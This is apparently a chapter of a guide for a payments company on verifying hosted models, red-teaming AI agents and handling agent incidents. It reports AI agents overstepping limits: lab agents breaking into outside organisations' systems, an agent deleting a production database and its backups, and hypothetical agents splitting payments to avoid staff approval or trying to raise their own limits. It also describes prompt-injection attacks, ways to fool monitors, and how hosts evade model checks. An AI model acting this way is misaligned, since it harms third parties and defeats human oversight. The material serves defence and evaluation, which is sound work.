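*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host keep a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Before a model chooses each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the last layer. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small ones, and it packs them into 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full set.

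To check an answer, the customer feeds the complete text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the largest activations. This is much faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a set of digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

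| What differed between the host and the checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the chips or the software | At most 28 |
| An added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose the limits after studying errors in some of the same tests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on new equipment. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit precision was also small, and running an 8-bit copy is an obvious way for a host to save money. The method takes little time, with 0.26 milliseconds per token for the host and 81 milliseconds for validation.

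A dishonest host can get around TOPLOC by having a cheaper model write the answer and then running the intended model over the finished text to make the fingerprint. If the cheaper model misreads $1,800 as $4,800, the answer still passes, because the fingerprint shows only that the intended model processed the text, not that it wrote it. The host still saves money because processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing one.

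Token-DiFR, one of the methods of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this loophole by also checking how the software chose each token. A model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If the host and the customer start from the same seed, the number that determines the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. The customer calculates a gap for each token:

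gap = (score + noise of the customer's token) − (score + noise of the host's token)

The noise is multiplied by the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The gap is zero when both sides pick the same token, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. Rounding can explain a small gap, but a large average gap over many tokens suggests a different model or setting.

It took only 300 tokens to distinguish a 4-bit copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from the original almost perfectly. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only results with false alarms below 1%, this took about 1,000 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, a reduction in the precision of the model's working memory, took up to 10,000. The standard version failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on this model, at least when the honest comparison included several types of equipment. If the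 invoice agent's replies are only 30 tokens long, the company would need about 33 replies to reach 1,000 tokens.

Hosts rarely share their seeds, but a customer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running a small Llama model this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least part of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra probably came from an older template for formatting the conversation, which is not evidence of cheating.

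### Comparing answers statistically

Gao and colleagues' method needs no help from the host and no access to the weights, as long as the customer has a trusted source of answers from the same model. The customer sends both services the same prompts several times and measures how often pairs of answers agree, position by position:

distance = agreement within the reference + agreement within the service − 2 × agreement between the two

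If both services run the same model in the same way, answers from different services agree about as often as answers from the same service, and the distance is close to zero. Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than $1.

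A host that alters only some of its answers is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a host that sends, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model. The customer needs the weights but only has to collect text. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

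Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore adjusts the temperature until the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than an honest host would normally produce.

The table shows how often 200 short answers, of up to 30 tokens each, revealed a substitute for the model Qwen3.8-27B.

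| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version, from an outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| A DeepSeek model | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services. But in one setting, where the previous version ran on the developer's own platform and wrote longer answers, the test detected the substitution in at most 7% of audits.

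Mei and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test on short answers, and it caught none of the main substitutions at 10%. Mei's team works for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the rival test itself, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result is still plausible, because a test designed to detect a complete switch could easily miss a partial one.

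Zhang and colleagues' test, IRIS, works without the weights, so it can also compare a reseller of a closed model with a trusted source. It asks both services for random numbers or strings, because different models' supposedly random outputs follow different patterns. When a host replaced 30% of answers, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, though this average covers only pairs of models that were different enough to qualify. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, because they differed in precision or low-level software. An alarm is therefore a reason to question the host but does not prove fraud.

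A host could also recognise a strange request for random digits and send it to the intended model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* makes the same objection to any test that relies on known prompts. Ordinary invoices would make better tests because the host can't easily tell them from the company's other traffic.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could show that the intended model ran unaltered, without trusted hardware or a second copy of the model. The host publishes a commitment that binds it to a specific set of weights. It then produces a mathematical proof that those weights turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) is designed to detect when a host substitutes a cheaper model, secretly reduces precision or returns a stored answer regardless of the input.

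The cost has kept such proofs out of ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, using a system called zkLLM, and 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Ong and colleagues give the same two figures but describe them as the times for validating and generating a proof. If every token needed its own 803-second proof, a 30-token reply would take:

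30 × 803 seconds = 24,090 seconds, or about 6.7 hours

The company processes 400 payments a day. A scheme that proved all 30 tokens together could be much faster, so this sum is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Proofs may be more useful for checking bills. Hosts usually charge by the token, including for reasoning the customer never sees. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that a false token count does not change the answer, so comparing texts cannot reveal it. It proposes using proofs to audit closed services.

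### How many answers to check

Suppose a host sends a share *p* of requests to another model, and the company checks *n* answers at random. If every check is perfect, the probability of finding no substituted answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 10% substitution rate:

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097

So 44 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. At a 1% substitution rate the company needs 459 checks, a little more than a day's invoices.

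Real checks miss some substituted answers. If a check catches only half of them, the company has to replace *p* with *p* ÷ 2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of checks needed. False alarms can be a bigger problem. If a check also wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 90 checks of an honest host have about a 60% chance of producing at least one flag. The company therefore can't accuse the host over a single flag and has to look for an unusually high number of them.

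At a 10% substitution rate, 270 checks are enough if the company acts only when it gets eight or more flags. An honest host would average about three flags and a dishonest one about 16, and the company would misjudge either less than 1% of the time.

| Quality of each check | Checks needed at 10% substitution | Checks needed at 1% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 44 | 459 |
| Recognises half of substituted answers | 90 | 919 |
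| Recognises half, and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers | About 270 | About 11,000 |

The last figure is so high because, at a 1% substitution rate, false alarms outnumber correct flags by about two to one. Most companies would find it more practical to improve the check than to run it 11,000 times, for example by rechecking each flagged answer with a slower method.

The formula assumes that substitutions happen at a steady rate, but faults often come in bursts. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, a company that checked one Sonnet 4 answer an hour would have had at most a 16% chance of noticing it. The company could run a few checks every hour to look for sudden faults and combine a month of results to look for a small, steady substitution.

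### What a customer can verify today

Verification depends largely on whether the customer can get the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods assume access to data that hosted services don't provide, such as internal activations or logs.

| How the company gets the model | What it can check now | What remains uncertain |
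|---|---|---|
| It runs an open-weight model itself | The signature, and the answers against a second trusted copy | Whether someone has tampered with its own server |
| A host runs an open-weight model | Answers at temperature zero; statistical tests; attestation, if the host offers it | Individual answers at other temperatures, unless the host shares its seeds |
| A reseller offers a closed model | Whether its answers resemble those from the developer's own service | Whether the reseller treats recognisable tests differently |
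| The developer runs its own closed model | Whether answers have changed since an earlier sample | Which model ran, and whether the earlier sample was sound |

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a statistical comparison does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

The company is fairly well placed to check the model behind its invoice agent. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could behave honestly only at temperature zero, where it expects checks, and cheat on everything else. But the agent only has to copy a supplier, an amount and a due date, so it doesn't need varied answers. The company can therefore send every invoice at temperature zero, store the answers, and later check a random sample against its own copy of the model. The host can't know which answers the company will check.

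If the coordinating agent uses a closed model, the company can't do this, but it can run a fixed set of test tasks every day and ask the developer about sudden changes in the results. The contract should also require the developer to give notice before changing the model or its settings, so that the company has time for the impact analysis in its overlay.

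## Testing agents before they are put to work

The company can confirm that the right model is running and still not know what the model will do with an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. To find out before release, the company can attack a copy of the payment system that isn't connected to the bank. The result depends heavily on the test setup, so two honest testers can report very different figures for the same model.

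### What a test has to fix

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures in a test. For an agent, the protocol has to specify at least seven things.

| What the test fixes | Choice for the payment system | Why it matters |
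|---|---|---|
| Task | Process a day's invoices, a few of which carry an attack | A test made up only of attacks can't show whether honest suppliers still get paid |
| Tools | The real tools and permissions, connected to a dummy bank | An agent without access to bank details can't fail by changing them |
| Model version | The exact version and settings | A new version may have new weaknesses |
| Surrounding software | All four agents, their instructions, the format checks and the payment limits | These can stop an attack that fools the model, or let it spread |
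| Attacker's knowledge | Testers may read every instruction and rule | An attacker who knows the rules can write around them |
| Number of attempts | Chosen before the test starts | More attempts usually find more successes |
| Criterion of success | A payment order or changed bank record that no employee requested | A narrower criterion gives a lower success rate |

The company needs a score for its whole system, but vendors usually publish scores for individual models. A model's score gives only a rough idea of how four agents with their own tools and limits will behave.

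### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

NIST's best-known test of agents used a model that is now largely outdated, but its lessons about method still hold. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent receives a legitimate task and then reads data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agents ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

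The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a fraudster wouldn't need to know much about a company's systems.

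Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure was low because the attacks were old, and a buyer who relied on it would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, because the chance of all 25 failing is less than one in a billion (0.43²⁵). Some attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them, while others needed only a second or third try.

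An average also hides differences in harm. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Downloading and running a malicious script succeeded often and could do great damage. So the payments company should count changes to bank details separately from, say, leaked due dates.

Anyone can repeat this kind of test. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* provides the framework as an installable package, and CAISI has released its own additions. A company can use the banking tasks to compare two models inexpensively before buying one, although the tasks don't include the company's own agents or rules.

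### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise. Gray Swan, a security company, invited the public to attack agents built on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the centre helped to design the analysis and would receive data from the competition.

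To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, an assistant reads a spoofed marketing email, marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and gives its user a summary that leaves the deadline out. Attackers saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

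They later tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The success rates were much higher, because each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded in the competition | Proven attacks that succeeded later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning switched on | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
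| Gemini 3 Pro | Did not take part | 16% |

The models date from 2025 and their developers have since released successors, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing between vendors. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the paper, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the hardest to attack. Participants saw only anonymised model names, which makes favouritism in the attacks less likely.

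Even the best result, a 0.5% attack success rate, is a problem for a payments company, because a fraudster who makes 200 attempts can expect one to succeed and an email costs almost nothing to send. Attacks also kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so the attackers had not exhausted the models' weaknesses.

The attack success rate depended heavily on whether success required concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of the attacks that the judges checked for it, and roughly half of these also met the test for concealment. If the payment agent sends $4,900 to a fraudster and then reports it, the company has still lost the money, so it should count harmful actions whether or not the agent conceals them.

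Attacks that beat strong models tended to work on weaker ones too. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that designers also need to limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text.

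### NIST's drafts on evaluation

AI 800-2 is NIST's attempt to turn experience from research such as the January 2025 experiments into voluntary guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guidance still cited the initial draft in July.

The draft's nine practices follow the order of a test. An evaluator first states what the test should measure and how people will use the result, then picks a benchmark that measures it. The next practices cover the protocol, the code, the runs and the search for bugs, and the last cover statistics, data sharing and careful claims. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft identifies internet access as a consequential choice, since a model with a browser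 may look up the answers. The draft also recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error with each score.

The draft does cover agents that work through many steps. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises its treatment of the software around the model, of budgets for tokens, time and cost, and of rules for when a long task should stop. But the comment points out that the draft treats a test as a single event and gives no guidance on what should trigger another test. Neither CAISI's announcement nor the published comments mention testing the messages between agents, through which the forged invoice caused its damage.

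Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises a different objection, that a single test run can't show whether an agent fails consistently. An agent that handles 70% of tasks correctly may always fail on the same 30%, or it may fail on different ones each time. The company could send the difficult invoices to staff in the first case, but in the second it wouldn't know which ones to send. The researchers therefore ran each task five times, and they want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic part of the protocol. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. In a customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model.

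The International Network's guidance is less useful here because it doesn't cover agent tests or red teaming and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other work. Its recommendation that people check a representative sample of any grades given by software still applies.

A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, may suit the company better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for organisations to build tests for their own purposes instead of relying on a general benchmark. NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026, so it will probably not publish the final text soon.

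### SC 42's testing series

In November 2025, ISO published Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119, SC 42's series on testing AI (ISO, 2025). It gives requirements and guidance on applying the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose their methods based on a system's risks. An assessor could use it to ask why the company tested changes to bank details more heavily than reminders to staff.

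Part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods. Formal methods prove mathematically that a design has a stated property, and they could work much better for the payment limits, which are ordinary software, than for the models. Part 3 seemed close to publication in mid-2026, but in August ANSI's shop still listed the second final draft, from ISO (2026).

Part 7, on red teaming, would help the company most but is at a much earlier stage. ISO registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026. It will offer "technology-agnostic guidance" on planning and carrying out attacks, so it should apply to agents but may have little detail on their tools and permissions. Part 8 is for generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. ISO listed it in June as a newly registered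 project with a working draft. It would suit a chatbot that answers questions about invoices better than the payment agent, which does harm through the orders it sends to the bank.

None of these four parts mentions multi-step agents or systems of several agents in its published scope. The company can still apply the general methods to such systems, but must work out for itself how to test a chain of four agents.

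### NIST's testbed with hidden data

Public tests lose value when developers train models on the questions, deliberately or not. NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July to avoid this. The developers of the tested models never see the test data. Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

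AITE, a NIST testbed, launched with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests over four phases but hasn't given dates for the phases. A group of companies could one day, for example, contribute a private set of invoices and learn which model reads them best. The testbed doesn't yet measure whether an agent resists an attacker.

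The payments company can copy the idea on a small scale by keeping a set of test invoices hidden from its vendor and from the staff who write the agents' instructions.

### A release test for the payment system

The test below uses invented quantities. It runs on a full copy of the system with a dummy bank, and the company releases the system only if it passes every stage.

| Stage | What the testers do | Amount | Pass mark |
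|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Process past invoices with known answers | 300 invoices, 50 of them five times each | No wrong payee or amount; staff receive at most 10% of invoices |
| Known attacks | Hide attacks from public and private collections in realistic invoices | 300 different attacks, one attempt each | No unrequested payment or record change |
| New attacks | Two skilled testers write attacks for this system | Five working days | The same |
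| Forged messages | Replace one agent's report or a shared record with a false one | Every connection between agents | The same |
| Fixed rules | Send forbidden orders directly, using each agent's credential | Every rule, just below, at and just above its limit | The system accepts every permitted order and rejects every other |

The first stage is there because a system that refuses every invoice would pass all the others.

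In the last stage, testers leave out the models and send forbidden requests directly to the checks. Suppose that 12 of the 300 known attacks get the supplier-records agent to try to change an account number, and that the token check stops all 12. If those were independent trials, the check's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With direct requests, testers can try the check thousands of times, including in ways that no agent attempted. They should also send several orders at once, since simultaneous payments could get past the weekly limit.

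Testers should record how often an attack misleads an agent, even when a fixed rule then blocks the resulting action. Otherwise an agent that obeys every hidden instruction would get the same result as one that obeys none, and the company using it would discover the difference only when someone loosened a rule.

An agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason, for example because the software that reads PDF files crashed before reaching the hidden line. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts of agent tests to catch cheating, and the same review would catch these false passes.

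### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose none of the 300 known attacks succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%

A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. If one attack succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need a total of 473 trials with no second success to bring it back below 1%. It should decide beforehand how many extra trials to run, because continuing until the result looks good makes a misleadingly low bound more likely.

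Independent trials are hard to achieve. If testers use 30 attacks ten times each, and each attack either always works or never does, they learn about only 30 attacks, and the bound is 9.5%. The release test therefore uses 300 different attacks, though even these may share an author or a technique. AI 800-3, NIST's report on the statistics of AI tests, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population that the questions represent.

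The 1% bound applies to future attacks only if they resemble a random draw from the same collection. An adaptive attacker, who changes methods after each failure, doesn't draw at random, so the bound doesn't hold even if the trials were independent. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 works every time. A test of 300 random phrasings has a 74% chance of missing all the phrasings that work. An attacker who finds one can put it in forty invoices, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to 100%.

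The fraudster may be able to practise in private instead of on the company's own system, where repeated failures might attract attention. The invoice agent's model is open-weight, so anyone who guesses which one it is can download a copy. Someone who guesses wrong can practise on a strong model and hope the attack transfers, as many attacks did in the competition.

A true rate of 1% would not offer much protection either, because a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

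The stage with new attacks addresses this problem directly, but it has no comparable formula. If two testers find nothing in five days, the company knows only that two people with their knowledge found nothing in that time. The company can make the result more informative by hiring testers who have broken similar systems and by recording how long they take to find each weakness. An agent fails the test whether the testers first succeed after twenty minutes or on the fifth day, but the two results call for different amounts of repair.

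### Testing again after a model update

These results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. In CAISI's experiments, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks written for it succeeded. In the later competition tests, Gemini 3 Pro resisted proven attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Settings can also matter. Kimi K2 followed 35% of proven attacks with reasoning switched off and 30% with it on. An update may make the payment agents safer, but the company can't assume that it will, or that the old bound still holds.

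The company's overlay already requires an analysis for a new model version, a new tool or an edited instruction. Each of these changes should also trigger a new test. Software can rerun the tests with honest invoices, known attacks, forged messages and fixed rules overnight. The five days of new attacks cost more, so the company might repeat them only for a new model or a tool that gives an agent more power. It might also add every successful attack to the collection for later tests. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, staff should go back to approving every payment until the agent passes the overnight tests.

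### Who sets the pass mark

No published NIST or ISO document appears to set a pass mark for an agent's resistance to prompt injection. AI 800-2 covers measurement and reporting, and Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 bases the choice of tests on risk. The Princeton writers want reliability thresholds to inform release decisions, as they do in aviation, but they don't propose a figure for payments. The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to physical safeguards, not to prompt injection.

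Attacks that succeed 1% of the time might be tolerable for an agent that books meeting rooms but ruinous for one that pays suppliers. NIST could therefore leave blanks for organizations to fill in, as SP 800-53 does, for the success rate, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts. Two companies that both claimed a rate "below 1%" would then have to disclose whether they had tried 300 old attacks or paid experts to write new ones.

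Until then, the company should start from how much it can afford to lose. Since no test can rule out a successful attack, it has to assume one will eventually succeed. Under the hourly limit and a one-hour hold, that attack could cost $40,000 if staff take three hours to notice it. If this is too much, the company should lower the limit or lengthen the hold before release, however well the agents did in the test.

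## Monitoring agents and responding to incidents

Companies that expect some attacks to succeed need a way to detect them and a plan to stop them. US agencies published advice on both in October 2026, after agents from several AI developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, one model accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model's malicious code ran on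 15 outside systems. A third model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. These runs tested hacking ability without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the rate is weak evidence about agents that pay suppliers. The delay in discovering the incidents is more relevant to the payments company. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic found it only when it reviewed its records about three months later.

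Google and Meta also reported escapes that summer. Many of the developers' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Nobody can confirm that estimate without records of what the agents did.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA introduces the terms "control incident" and "near-miss". A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and they exist to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

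An action counts as instructed even if the instruction came from an adversary with no right to give it, such as a fraudster who hides a line of text in an invoice. The agencies therefore don't treat prompt injection, or a backdoor deliberately planted in a model, as the primary cause of a control incident.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone telling it to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as in one of the agencies' examples, an unauthorised financial transaction.

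| Event at the payments company | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an invoice leads the agents to pay a fraudster $4,900 | No | An adversary gave the instruction, so it is a cybersecurity incident |
| The payment agent splits a $9,800 invoice in two to avoid staff approval | Yes | Nobody told it to, and it defeats human oversight |
| The payment agent tries to raise its own limit and the payment system refuses | Probably a near-miss | The control held, but the agent tried to get past it |
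| The supplier-records agent miscopies a digit | Probably not | It made a mistake but didn't get round a control |

The distinction is useful for counting incidents, because otherwise a wave of fraud would look like a wave of disobedient agents.

Classifying an incident is much less useful when an alert arrives. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article argues that investigators rarely know an agent's intent during an incident, but do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The point is sound despite BeyondTrust's commercial interest. The company should stop the payments first and classify the incident later.

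The word "significant" also needs a definition. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so each organisation has to decide whether an unauthorised payment of $50 counts.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

The guidance groups its ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

Preparation covers technical controls (practice 1) and people (practice 2). Operators should limit what each agent can access, which websites and servers it can reach, and which other agents it can message. Where possible, they should run agents on infrastructure that they discard after each job, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For the payments company, a forgotten test account with access to the bank is therefore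 a problem even if no outsider knows about it.

Under the second practice, organisations set criteria for severity, run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. For example, a supplier that receives a strange message from one of an organisation's agents should know whom to call. Independent auditors should assess the controls, and senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a run or deployment starts.

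Operators monitor for unexpected activity (practice 3) and protect the monitors (practice 4). The National Law Review lists the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network as four layers to watch. Operators can also place "canaries", decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. For example, the company could add a fake supplier to its files, and any change to that supplier's bank details would raise an alarm.

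Monitors need protection because an agent's output may contain text designed to deceive them. A hidden line in an invoice could mislead a monitoring model into treating the payment as already approved by finance staff. Ordinary software that counts changes of bank details doesn't process the line, so it isn't affected. Johnson notes that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people can't read so much data.

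The response stage consists of collecting evidence (practice 5) and shutting down undesired activity (practice 6). Operators preserve logs, rejected requests and, if needed for an investigation, the model's weights. People verify the key facts, and a model from a different family cross-checks them. Operators also check similar agents for the same failure, revoke any credentials the failed agent accessed and rebuild compromised systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a shutdown policy should cover the failure of a monitor as well as misbehaviour by an agent. For example, the company's agents should stop making payments if its alerts fail.

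Recovery (practice 7) requires operators to check containment before they restart anything. They rebuild from verified copies, test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The practice also covers what the agencies call training-safe recovery, which means that recovery must not make later problems harder to detect. Training a model against the behaviour its monitors caught might teach it to hide that behaviour. A company that rents its model can leave this part of recovery to the developer.

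The reporting stage covers affected parties (practice 8), government (practice 9) and the public (practice 10). Organisations should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it used only to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. After meeting any legal duty to report, they can volunteer details of incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. A near-miss may be well worth sharing even if no report is required.

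Much of this is specific enough for an assessor to check, such as whether the company replayed the incident before restarting. The agencies also want operators to be able to stop an agent "rapidly", but an assessor would need a limit in minutes to check that.

### Who the practices are for

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the document primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA's description, quoted by The Vanguard USA, is narrower and emphasises unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The document says its practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents", so the payments company isn't excluded, but few of the details are meant for companies like it.

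Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. He is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud services, so he benefits if companies decide they can't depend on an AI developer's investigation. The guidance does offer victims notification, timelines and transcripts, but it is voluntary, so a company that an agent has broken into can't insist on any of them. The company may not even know it has something to ask for until the developer checks its own records.

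Ordinary deployers have a similar complaint. They have no model weights or training checkpoints to preserve and may never see the model's reasoning, but they still have incidents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes one in May at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

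The PocketOS case also tests the new definition. If the agent had permission to delete things, it broke no explicit rule. The deletion would still count as a control incident if "implicit" policies include the obvious one against deleting the whole database. A company can avoid that argument by writing the rule down and having software enforce it.

IT Brew also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent. That figure depends on what each respondent counted as an incident.

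### NIST's planned revision of its incident guide

Most organisations would look first to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. Its third revision follows the functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response guidance (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, NIST workshop, 14 May 2026).

More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its findings in IR 8621 on 2 November. One finding concerns containment. Responders often disconnect an infected computer, but if an agent holds credentials for a dozen connected services, this may leave those services open to misuse. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. At the payments company, this means withdrawing the payment agent's authority everywhere, as well as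 switching off the machine it runs on.

Participants also found that monitoring networks and logins can miss prompt injection, and they wanted records of the steps between what an agent reads and what it does. Those records may contain personal or confidential information, so using them to investigate an incident can conflict with protecting privacy.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, possibly with a separate part for misuse and malfunction. It may also update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, to cover evidence about models and agents. A new community of interest and a task group in NIST's AI consortium will contribute. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines, so the company shouldn't postpone its own incident plan until the revision appears.

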